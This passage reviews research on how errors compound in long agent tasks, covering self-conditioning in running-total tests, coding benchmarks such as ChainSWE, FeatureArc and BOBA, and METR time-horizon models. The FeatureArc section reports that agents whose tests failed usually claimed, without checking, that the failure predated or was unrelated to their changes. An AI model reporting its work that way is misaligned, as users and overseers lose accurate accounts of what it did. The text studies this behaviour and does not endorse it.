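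An agent can fail a long task because it lacks a fact, chooses a bad plan or carries out a good plan badly. Sinha and colleagues studied execution by itself by giving the model the facts in a dictionary and the plan as a sequence of words. Models were almost perfect at looking up single words and at adding pairs of numbers, and became less reliable only when they had to keep a running total.

Turn accuracy is the share of rollouts in which the total changes by the right amount in a given turn, whether or not the previous total was right. This is a form of follow-through scoring. Suppose the total should be 57 but the model has reported 61, and the next word is worth −64. An answer of −3 then counts as correct, and the true total, −7, counts as wrong.

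Task accuracy is stricter and counts a rollout only if every turn so far was right, like full-task success. Horizon length is the first step at which task accuracy falls below a chosen level, usually 50%. If every step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the horizon is

$$H_{0.5} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step would have a horizon of 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy a horizon of 693. A small gain on a short test can therefore mean a large gain on a long task.

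With one word per turn, all but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its rollouts. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same result.

Earlier mistakes can't explain this short horizon, because contamination doesn't affect full-task success, as in the three-step example in the first section. Past errors can affect only turn accuracy.

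### Separating past errors from the length of the history

Turn accuracy fell as the task went on. The growing length of the history or the growing number of mistakes in it could have caused this, and the two increase together in an ordinary rollout. Sinha and colleagues separated the two effects by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and choosing what share was wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100. The drop from turn 1 to turn 100 with a fully correct history shows the effect of length. Any further drop when the history contains errors shows the effect of the errors, because the length is the same.

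Both effects appeared. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even after a history with no errors, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the second effect self-conditioning. They publish the accuracies as graphs without a table, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Larger models stayed more accurate over a long history, but self-conditioning grew with model size.

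Their explanation is that language models learn largely by predicting the most likely next piece of text, and a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer a likely continuation. This could also explain the effect of size, since larger models are better predictors and might follow the pattern more closely.

The experiment isolates contamination through text unusually well. In the greenhouse task, a badly filled tray left the pupil with bad data. Here, an earlier error doesn't make the next sum harder, since adding −64 to 61 is as easy as adding it to 57. Differences in ability cannot explain the result, because the same model faced every error rate. The later words were fixed in advance, which avoids a problem with editing a reply in an ordinary conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) acknowledges that the user's later messages stay the same after such an edit, although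 a real user might have responded differently to the edited reply.

A model that detected the errors and returned to the true total would lose credit under turn accuracy. Such corrections are unlikely to explain the drop, because without reasoning, even the large models failed to add the numbers for two words in a single turn and could hardly have recalculated 99 turns.

Models may not respond to planted errors as they do to their own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to notice and correct errors inserted into chains of reasoning. The training did not significantly improve performance, largely because the models' own errors differed from the inserted ones. Even when models caught their own mistakes, they often repeated them. Past errors in a natural rollout could therefore have a larger or smaller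 effect than Sinha and colleagues measured.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to natural conditions. Nine models wrote air traffic control messages over 36 turns, reading either their own earlier messages or the real ones. On average across all prompts, reading the real history did not significantly change one measure of similarity to the correct messages, but it improved a simpler measure of word overlap for every model. The difference was large under one overly detailed prompt. Models that read their own messages drifted away from the correct ones within ten turns and never recovered, while those that read the real messages stayed steady. One model replied "Roger" three times in a row and missed a required handoff. It got the handoff right once the researchers restored the real history. Real messages also show a model how to phrase its own, so the improvement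 may not come entirely from the absence of errors.

### Reasoning models

Self-conditioning disappeared when Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models reason before answering. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every error rate, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete tasks instead of continuing a pattern, or that the models may have benefited because the set-up removed their earlier reasoning after each turn.

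Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not bring the same benefit. These models stopped reasoning if earlier turns contained only answers, so the researchers had to keep the earlier reasoning in the history and plant errors in that too. Gemma3's history therefore contained far more faulty text than Qwen3's, and the comparison cannot show whether Qwen3's training protected it or the smaller amount of faulty text did.

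Later experiments, which changed the task as well as the models, suggest that reasoning gives only partial protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing a new one. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 653 fairly hard puzzles.

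| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3 | 32.9 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Nemotron-7B | 75.4 | 46.0 | 34.8 |
| Nemotron-32B | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |

With two wrong drafts, both Qwen3 models lost about 53 points, while in the other two families the larger model lost less than the smaller one. Length alone probably didn't cause these losses, because correct drafts generally improved performance. On most tasks, telling a model that a draft was wrong did not restore its accuracy.

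The strongest models' scores fell much less. On ten hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-5's score fell from 88.8% with no draft to 86.3% with two wrong drafts, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 98.8% to 95.0%.

The Qwen3 results may differ between the two studies because a wrong draft is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, so the model can copy its method. A wrong total from turn 40 contains nothing useful for turn 100. Cheng and colleagues found that models' new solutions to the Game of 24 were closer in structure to a wrong draft when the models had seen that draft.

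Stronger commercial models can still do badly when their context contains a wrong answer to the same question. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with wrong answers that came either from the user or from the model's own earlier turns. Performance fell by 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. Smaller models' performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five, which resembles the effect of raising the error rate in the running-total task.

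Nam and colleagues also reduced the problem with reinforcement learning on conversations containing planted mistakes, which improved performance in bad contexts by 43% to 60% compared with the same training without the mistakes. Wu and colleagues had little success with planted errors, but they used supervised learning, in which a model imitates corrections written for it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and learns from the results. The training method may therefore matter as much as the source of the errors.

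### Checking and trimming the history

Sinha and colleagues tried two main ways to reduce self-conditioning without retraining. The first was to tell the model to check its previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. This helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks added so much text that the models ran out of room sooner, and their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

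In the second, the model saw only its most recent turns. Gemma3-12B performed better the fewer turns it saw. Trimming both removes errors and shortens the history, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. Trimming also works here only because the next total depends only on the last total and the new words. In a customer service task, it could remove a request from 30 turns ago that the agent still needs.

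Cleaning the history can also backfire when the agent's actions have changed something outside the text. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied this with gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 unfinished planning tasks in which another model had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong meal in a weekly plan. They edited the history but left the wrong value in the plan. Then they let the new model continue and checked up to three of the entries that still needed the right value.

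| History shown to the model | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With an added note containing no useful information | 51% |
| With an added note identifying the error and giving the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had saved the right value | 44% |

The last two histories both contained the right value, but the truthful note improved performance while the rewritten history reduced it. An error in the history can mislead a model, but it is also evidence that something needs fixing. Most of the gain from the truthful note came from the entry it named. Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain why the loss from the rewritten history was larger on the other entries. The two edits also differ in source as well as truth, since the note is a message from the user and the rewritten history is part of the agent's own record.

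This limits what we can conclude about agents from the running-total experiment. In that experiment, the text is the whole state of the task, so correcting the text corrects everything. In a task like ChainSWE, an experimenter who removed the errors from the conversation but left the faulty code in place could make the agent's position worse.

### Reading agents' failures

To see whether self-conditioning occurs in more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read through a published collection of failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated with the reasons for failure. They looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run broke down. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, 48% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. One WebShop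 agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

Sinha and colleagues warn that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is partly subjective, which they give as a reason to use a controlled task. The percentages also measure only a resemblance, which doesn't establish a cause. An agent that misunderstands how the shop's search works could make the same mistake ten times without being influenced by the first nine. The mistakes would then be dependent because they share a context, but the transcript would look much the same as if earlier mistakes had caused later ones.

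In ALFWorld, a planning program can locate an early mistake without relying on a reader's judgement, because it can calculate how many turns the best route to the goal still needs. *PivotOPD* (2026) used such a program to look for a pivotal turn, where an agent first moved away from completing the task. The program found one in 155 of 262 failed runs (59%) by three Qwen3 models, but this figure measures something different from the 48%. A wrong move changes the simulated room as well as the history, so the count cannot show which caused the later trouble.

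### A million steps with a fresh context for each

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) trimmed away almost all of the history by giving every step to a new model call. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $D$ disks takes $2^D - 1$ moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution were reliable only up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves.

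Each call received the rules, a strategy for choosing the next move, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returned one move and the resulting position, and both were included in the next call. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before answering.

The system chose each step by voting. It kept asking for answers until one had three more votes than any other, a rule known as first-to-ahead-by-$k$, with $k = 3$. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were more likely to come from confused reasoning. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

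Suppose that a single answer is right with probability $p$, that errors are independent, and that only one wrong answer competes with the right one. The probability of completing $s$ steps is then

$$\left[1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

At an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what Meyerson and colleagues observed for answers of normal length, a system without voting would have almost no chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of two votes would raise the chance to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a much longer task would need few extra votes.

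Voting had barely helped Gemma3-12B in the running-total task. One likely reason is that all the votes in a turn came from a model reading the same history, and voting cannot remove a mistake that most voters share. Fresh contexts prevent the history from causing shared mistakes, but a difficult position can still cause them. In one step of the Towers of Hanoi run, which needed 18 rounds of voting, two different wrong answers competed with the right one. Examples of both came from mistaking the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

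A fresh context differs from an oracle reset because the position passed to the next call came from the model's own answer. If a wrong move had won the vote, every later call would have started from the wrong position. The fresh contexts prevented contamination through earlier text, and the voting kept errors out of the position. Meyerson and colleagues used both, so the perfect run does not show how much the fresh contexts contributed.

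The method suits tasks that people already know how to break into steps, because someone must decide in advance what counts as a step and what each call needs to know. The steps must also be small enough that the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. In the Towers of Hanoi, the strategy determines exactly one correct move from each position, and the position contains everything else a call needs to know. Giving each call several steps would quickly become expensive, because sequences of moves that contain mistakes rarely match exactly.

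Meyerson and colleagues describe early work on tasks that the system has to divide up for itself. In multiplication, models voted on how to split each problem as well as on the answers, and the system eventually solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Each multiplication problem has one right answer, so a program can compare votes exactly. Two correct fixes for the same software bug may share hardly any code, so a vote based on exact matches would count them as different answers.

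## ChainSWE: giving coding agents a correct starting state for each bug

A coding agent's errors stay in the code, where they can spoil later work even if the agent starts each job in a new conversation. ChainSWE measures this effect by comparing agents that build on their own earlier fixes with agents whose code is reset to a correct starting state before each bug (an "oracle reset").

Jin and colleagues grouped 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains. Ninety-seven chains have three bugs, two have four and one has five. The bugs in each chain come from one project and are in date order, and the developers' fixes for them overlap in the files, functions or classes they changed. To check each chain, the researchers applied the developers' fixes in order and confirmed that each one made its bug's tests pass without breaking tests that had passed before.

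### Three ways to start the next bug

In the correct-start mode, the researchers rebuild the project before each bug and apply the developers' fixes for all the earlier ones. An agent that failed on the first bug starts the second as if it had succeeded, much like a pupil after a convergence point in PISA. In the own-code mode, the agent's changes stay in the project, right or wrong, but each bug begins with a new conversation. The third mode also keeps the conversation, so the agent can see what it read, tried and concluded while working on earlier bugs.

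Seven models worked in each mode with three ways of managing a long transcript: keeping all of it, replacing the older part with a summary once the transcript passed 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or having helper agents read and edit files. In all 21 combinations of model and method, agents fixed fewer bugs when they started from their own code (36.5% on average) than when they started from correct code (58.9%).

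The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed at each position in the three-bug chains.

| Model and mode | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, correct start | 61.2 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.5, own code | 62.5 | 40.5 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5.5, own code and conversation | 61.9 | 44.7 | 37.8 |
| Average of seven models, correct start | 55.4 | 62.8 | 64.9 |
| Average of seven models, own code | 55.8 | 34.9 | 21.9 |
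| Average of seven models, own code and conversation | 55.4 | 35.3 | 23.2 |

All three modes start the first bug from the same code, and their success rates on that bug are almost the same. Agents given a correct starting state for each bug did better on later bugs than on the first, so the steep fall in success rates in the other two modes can't be due to later bugs being harder.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because some of the published figures conflict. Jin and colleagues report an average success rate from the agent's own code of 36.5% overall but at least 37.2% for every source dataset, and an overall average can't be lower than every group's average. Weighting the datasets by their number of chains gives about 57% from a correct start and 49.5% from the agent's own code. That gap of about 7.5 points is a third of the headline gap.

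Keeping the full transcript seemed to work best. By the third bug, agents working from their own code fixed 27.7% with the full transcript, 20.6% with summaries and 17.5% with helper agents. Jin and colleagues suggest that summaries and helpers lose information. But in the own-code runs that used summaries, the longest transcript in a chain averaged only about 42,000 tokens, so many chains probably never triggered a summary. Chance or some other difference between the runs may explain part of the gap between full transcripts and summaries.

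### Why whole-chain success barely fell

The small fall in whole-chain success, from 20.0% to 17.0%, fits the three-step example. An agent that leaves the first bug unfixed fails the whole chain in either mode, and a reset only helps it fix later bugs.

Multiplying the average own-code rates in the table would give a whole-chain rate of only 4.3%, a quarter of the real one. The successes are concentrated in the same attempts. Agents fixed the third bug in 21.9% of attempts and the whole chain in 17.0%, so in only about 5% of attempts did they fix the third bug after failing an earlier one. At least 65% of attempts had an earlier failure, since agents fixed the second bug in only 34.9%. On these figures, an agent building on its own code fixed the third bug at most about 8% of the time after an earlier failure. With resets, the same calculation gives at least 56%. (The few longer chains make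 both numbers approximate.)

The 3-point drop concerns attempts in which every fix so far had passed its tests. A drop of about this size would be expected if an agent's chance of fixing each later bug fell from 64% to 59% when it built on its own passing fixes instead of the developers' fixes. Passing fixes can leave hidden damage, but the main loss comes after a failed fix.

### Chain errors

Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the agent failed a later bug from its own code but fixed it from a correct start. In the set-up that kept the full transcript, they count 318 chain errors among 663 failures on second and third bugs, or 48%. (The success rates by position imply about 900 such failures, so this count also fits the smaller gap better.)

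Among the chain errors that could be traced to one shared file, the earlier fix had changed too little about nine times as often as too much. In one extreme case, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote a script that reproduced a bug but never edited the file containing the bug. The next bug was in the same file. The model fixed it when given a correct starting state, but in the chain its fix failed several tests. In another chain, GPT-5.5 changed only two of the seven files that the developers' fix changed, and after its next fix the test suite would not load.

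In about 40% of chain errors, the agent's new fix broke a test that had been passing. In 25%, the bug stayed unfixed but nothing else broke, and in 34% the agent produced no usable fix or left the tests unable to run.

Under-editing may not always be the agent's fault. The instructions were to make "minimal changes", which discourages the wider clean-up that developers often do alongside a fix. Jin and colleagues measure under-editing against the developers' fix, and they acknowledge that later tests sometimes depend on work that no earlier bug report mentioned. An agent can then fix everything in the bug report and still spoil the next step.

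### Why conversation history rarely helped

Keeping the conversation raised the average success rate only from 36.5% to 36.9%. Six of the seven models changed little. GPT-5.5 gained 7 to 8 points with summaries or helper agents but scored slightly lower when it kept the full transcript. Jin and colleagues argue that the damage is already in the code, so a longer conversation cannot undo it.

That explanation is incomplete, because an agent can repair damaged code if it notices the damage. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that agents rarely notice it. They gave ten newer agents 73 software features to build in two to ten stages, and each agent kept its code and conversation throughout. Hidden tests checked each stage, but the agents never saw the results. In stages that followed a failure, the agents missed the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They noticed it in 50 stages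 and repaired it in 34 of those. Three language models assigned these labels by majority vote, and a human reviewer agreed with 56 of the 60 labels checked.

The agents' own tests were a poor guide to whether their code worked. After a failed stage, 713 of the next stages ended with the agent's final test passing, but only 24.5% of those stages passed the hidden tests for the new work. When its final test failed, the agent usually said the failure was unrelated to its changes or had existed before them, but it rarely checked by running the test on the earlier code.

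History can also have opposite effects that cancel out. It might remind an agent of unfinished work but also lead it to repeat past mistakes, as in the running-total task. ChainSWE reports only the net effect.

### The agent's own code or its mistakes

In the own-code mode, the earlier code comes from the agent instead of the developers, and some of it is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, object that both ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone, another coding benchmark, make these two changes at once, and they report experiments that separate the two changes. Their benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests from 140 Python projects, with hidden tests after every request.

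The first comparison was between two correct starting points: code the model had written for all earlier requests, retrying until it passed the hidden tests, and code the developers had written. Across 11 models, the average success rate on the next request was only about 1 point lower when the model built on its own code, and no model lost more than 3.6 points. This agrees with the small fall in whole-chain success in ChainSWE.

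The table shows how often three models failed the request right after a mistake they had not noticed, counting only the tests for that request.

| Model | After its own correct work | After its own unnoticed mistake | Same requests as in the previous column, from the developers' code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |

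GPT-6 Astra's failure rate was 24 points higher after a mistake than after correct work. But the requests that followed its mistakes were unusually hard, and it failed 13.5% of them even when it started from the developers' code. The faulty code therefore accounts for about 15 of the 24 points. For Kimi K3, the faulty code accounts for the whole difference. For Fable 5, the remaining difference is 8.7 points, which is small enough to be due to chance.

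The last column is an oracle reset, a useful comparison that FeatureArc lacks. Wang and colleagues found that agents passed the tests for a new stage 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Comparing different agents on the same stage narrows the gap only slightly, to 72.6% against 29.0%. This comparison controls for the stage's difficulty, but the agents that had failed earlier were probably weaker on average.

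The harm from an earlier mistake also seems to vary widely between benchmarks. After failing a request, the five models that Cuadron and Gupta tested still completed 70% to 78% of next requests, compared with 22.6% in FeatureArc. One likely reason is that FeatureArc's stages all extend a single feature and are much larger. Their median size is 426 changed lines in the developers' version, compared with 73 for the requests in BOBA.

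Cuadron and Gupta also tried a rescue in which they told the agent only that its last submission had failed and gave it one attempt to repair the code. Five models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes. After a successful repair, they failed 3% to 12% of next requests, compared with 23% to 31% after an unsuccessful one. Mistakes that are easy to repair may also be less harmful, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of the rescue. Still, the message revealed far less than an oracle reset does, and the agent had to find the fault itself.

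### What else the gap may contain

ChainSWE's gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary maintenance because of how its chains were chosen. Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, fixed more than half of its bugs from correct starts, which means at least two in a three-bug chain. They wanted to exclude bugs that were too hard. This is reasonable, because a bug that an agent can't fix from any starting point can't be used to measure the effect of contamination. But such bugs would show no gap, so if they made up half of ordinary work and the rest behaved like ChainSWE's, a 22-point gap would shrink to 11.

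A correct start also lets the agent see the developers' fixes for earlier bugs. Because the bugs overlap, the agent may learn from those fixes where to look next or how the project handles similar problems. Success from a correct start rose from 55.4% on the first bug to 64.9% on the third, which is consistent with this, though the later bugs may just be easier. PISA's rescues had a similar side effect when a teammate's remark hinted at a better reply.

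The reset supplied both the developers' fixes for earlier bugs and their tests. Jin and colleagues describe the own-code mode as carrying forward only the agent's changes. If agents in that mode lacked the earlier tests, that explains part of the gap. In BOBA, making earlier tests visible raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for the two models with reliable data on this, regardless of who had written the code.

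Scoring may also add to the gap. ChainSWE counts a bug as fixed only if all its tests pass, including those that already passed just before the developers fixed it. These can include tests for earlier bugs, which the developers had already fixed by then. An agent that missed the first bug would then fail the second even with a perfect fix. The case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote only a script looks like an example, since some of the "previously passing" tests that failed could have been for the bug it had skipped. BOBA avoids this double penalty by counting only the tests for the new request. A difference in scoring rules might also explain why ChainSWE's published figures imply two different gaps, though nothing in them confirms it.

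Chance affects the count of chain errors more than it affects the averages. An agent may fix a bug in one run and fail to fix it in another, even when starting from identical code. If every bug had a 58% chance of being fixed in any run, 58% of the failures in one run would become successes in a second run, even without contamination. That is more than the 48% that Jin and colleagues label as chain errors. If instead each bug were either always or never fixed, chance would produce no chain errors. The actual effect of chance must lie between these two cases.

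The first bug in each chain can be used to measure this. Agents start it from the same code in both modes, so if an agent fixes it in one mode and fails in the other, the mismatch is due to chance. Jin and colleagues could count these mismatches and compare their share of first-bug failures with the 48% for later bugs. Success rates on the first bug are nearly equal in the two modes, but this doesn't show that mismatches are rare, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

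Results from BOBA suggest that chance could have a substantial effect. Ten models each attempted every chain eight times. On average, they completed 51% of chains in a single attempt and 71% at least once in eight. About two-fifths of failed attempts were therefore on chains that the same model completed in another attempt. Single bugs may be more predictable than chains of 20 requests, but a label based on one run in each mode could easily change if the runs were repeated.

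### EvoArena: a reset after every step

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoArena*, use the reset throughout. One part of their benchmark, SWE-Chain-Evo, has 50 chains of 5 to 15 software updates from 12 projects. After each step they discard the agent's changes and apply the developers' update before the next one. They do this to separate an agent's ability to work with a changing codebase from the accumulated effect of its own failed changes. (Lam, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the similar name SWE-Chain for a benchmark with the opposite design, in which each package upgrade builds on the agent's own code.)

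A chain's score in EvoArena is the share of its steps that the agent completes before its first failure. An agent that completes four steps of a ten-step chain and then fails gets 40%, however well it does afterwards. If the agent completes each step independently with probability $p$, the expected score for a chain of $L$ steps is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + \cdots + p^L}{L}.$$

GPT-5.5 completed 49.7% of steps. If success on each step were independent of the others, its average chain score would be about 11.5% given the lengths of EvoArena's chains, close to the 12.2% that Xu and colleagues report. Across all eight models, however, the average chain score was 10.0%, about twice the 5% expected from their step rates under independence.

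The agent's earlier code cannot cause that extra dependence, because the reset removes that code. Some projects may be easier for a given model than others, which would concentrate its successes in the same chains. Like PISA's convergence points, oracle resets can stop one error from causing the next without removing the effects of a shared context.

EvoArena has no own-code mode, so it cannot measure how much harm an agent's mistakes do. The harm might be smaller than in ChainSWE, because only 29.8% of EvoArena's later steps change a file that an earlier step had changed. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests whether agents can cope with code that already contains another agent's attempt at the same task, a starting point that a reset also leaves out.

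EvoArena's step scores apply best to teams that review and correct each change before asking for the next. An unsupervised agent will probably complete fewer steps than those scores indicate, because nobody will replace its failed changes with the developers' code. Its chance of getting a whole sequence right may be only slightly lower than with those corrections, as it was in ChainSWE.

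## SWE-Milestone, time horizons and the horizon residual: what separate stages predict

An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete only 11% of ten-step tasks, even if no step affects any other. A low score on a long task is therefore weak evidence that length makes the individual steps harder. Evaluators need to compare the score with the success rate they would expect if a longer task only gave the agent more chances to fail. They can estimate that rate from how success falls with length across many tasks, or from how often the agent passes each stage of one task when the stages are run separately.

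### Ord's half-life model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarises an agent's ability by its time horizon. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the human time at which that curve reaches 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon may need far less than two hours to finish a task that takes people two hours.

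A very simple rule fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, according to Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* For every minute that a task would take a human, the agent has the same chance of failing. The agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. If its 50% horizon is $H$, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/H}.$$

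This is the rule $p^n$ with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. METR records only whole-task results, so its data cannot confirm either point directly.

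The rule predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, since setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = H \ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5 fits less well. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relays METR's figures of 25 minutes and 2 hours 17 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. With a constant failure rate, GPT-5 would have had an 88% chance of success at 25 minutes instead of 80%.

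Figures for newer models are patchy but seem to show the same pattern. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos, which would mean a 50% horizon of 9.6 hours under a constant failure rate. On the day METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it began warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the real 50% horizon was probably longer than 16 hours. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, Ord's rule predicts an 80% horizon of about 13 hours.

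The ratio also depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a later analysis of METR's data, Zhao (2026) obtained a slope for GPT-5 that implies a ratio of 0.29, much closer to Ord's prediction. METR also corrected a mistake in its own fits, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

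Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls during the task if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model and mostly near 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15 between the two horizons. The estimate of $k$ for humans was 0.37. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found the consistency across models convincing, but warned that Hamilton's and METR's curves disagree badly at high reliability. Hamilton's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as METR's, and the data do not clearly favour either curve.

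### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The overall failure rate can fall over the course of a task even when each agent's own rate stays constant, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents make fewer mistakes as they settle in.

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks of four stages each. It passes each stage of the easy task with probability 0.9 and each stage of the hard one with probability 0.3. It completes the easy task 66% of the time and the hard one 0.8% of the time, for an average of 33%. An analyst who knew only the average stage rate, 0.6, would predict $0.6^4$, or 13%.

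The failure rate also appears to fall. Across both tasks, the agent fails 40% of first stages, then 25%, 16% and 12% of the second, third and fourth stages it reaches. This happens because attempts at the hard task drop out early, so the later stages come mostly from the easy one, not because the agent has changed. It is the same effect of shared context described in the first section, which raised full-task success above $p^n$ without any step helping another.

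Ord mentioned the possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data suggest that it matters a lot. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six results would agree on only 3% of tasks.

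Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can produce any curve of METR's type that is no steeper than a certain slope. Such a mixture can also produce Hamilton's curves with $k$ below 1. A curve of success against task length therefore cannot show that the failure rate falls within a task, however much data goes into it.

Repeated runs can help show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If the first two stages of the easy and hard tasks are attempted twice, both attempts succeed with probability $0.81^2$ on the easy task and $0.09^2$ on the hard one. The average is 33%, the same as for a single attempt at four stages. With constant failure rates, two runs of a task are as risky as one run of a task twice as long, whatever the mix of difficulty. The doubled task is riskier than the two runs if the failure rate rises as the task goes on, and safer if it falls.

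Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. None of the main analyses showed a falling failure rate for any model. In the older release, the results suggested a rising failure rate for the five most capable models. These results used pairs of runs from different batches, because runs that start together may fail together for technical reasons. In the newer release, the results suggested a rising failure rate for three of five models. However, when Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would take, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

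The test makes the demanding assumptions that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. Even if both hold, a rise could mean either that errors accumulate or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI was nearly flat between 2 and 30 human minutes and rose steadily outside that range. Difficulty therefore increases much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

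Errors in the human times matter less for this question than for the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplied all the times by the same factor would not change the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons, but the ratio would change if that factor grew with task length.

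A single attempt can fail suddenly even when the curve across tasks is smooth. With a constant failure rate, an agent may work without error for hours and then ruin the whole attempt at an unpredictable moment. Erratic breakdowns in individual runs are evidence against gradual decline within a run, but they are what we would expect under Ord's original rule.

Testing the same task at different lengths avoids most of the problem of mixed difficulty. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models this way and found that success fell with length unless the task was trivial for the model. The rate of decline depended on both the model and the task. The paper warns that a good result at 8 steps is little guide to performance at 32. An agent that is 95% reliable at each step would complete 66% of 8-step tasks and 19% of 32-step tasks.

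### SWE-Milestone: the same work with and without a reset

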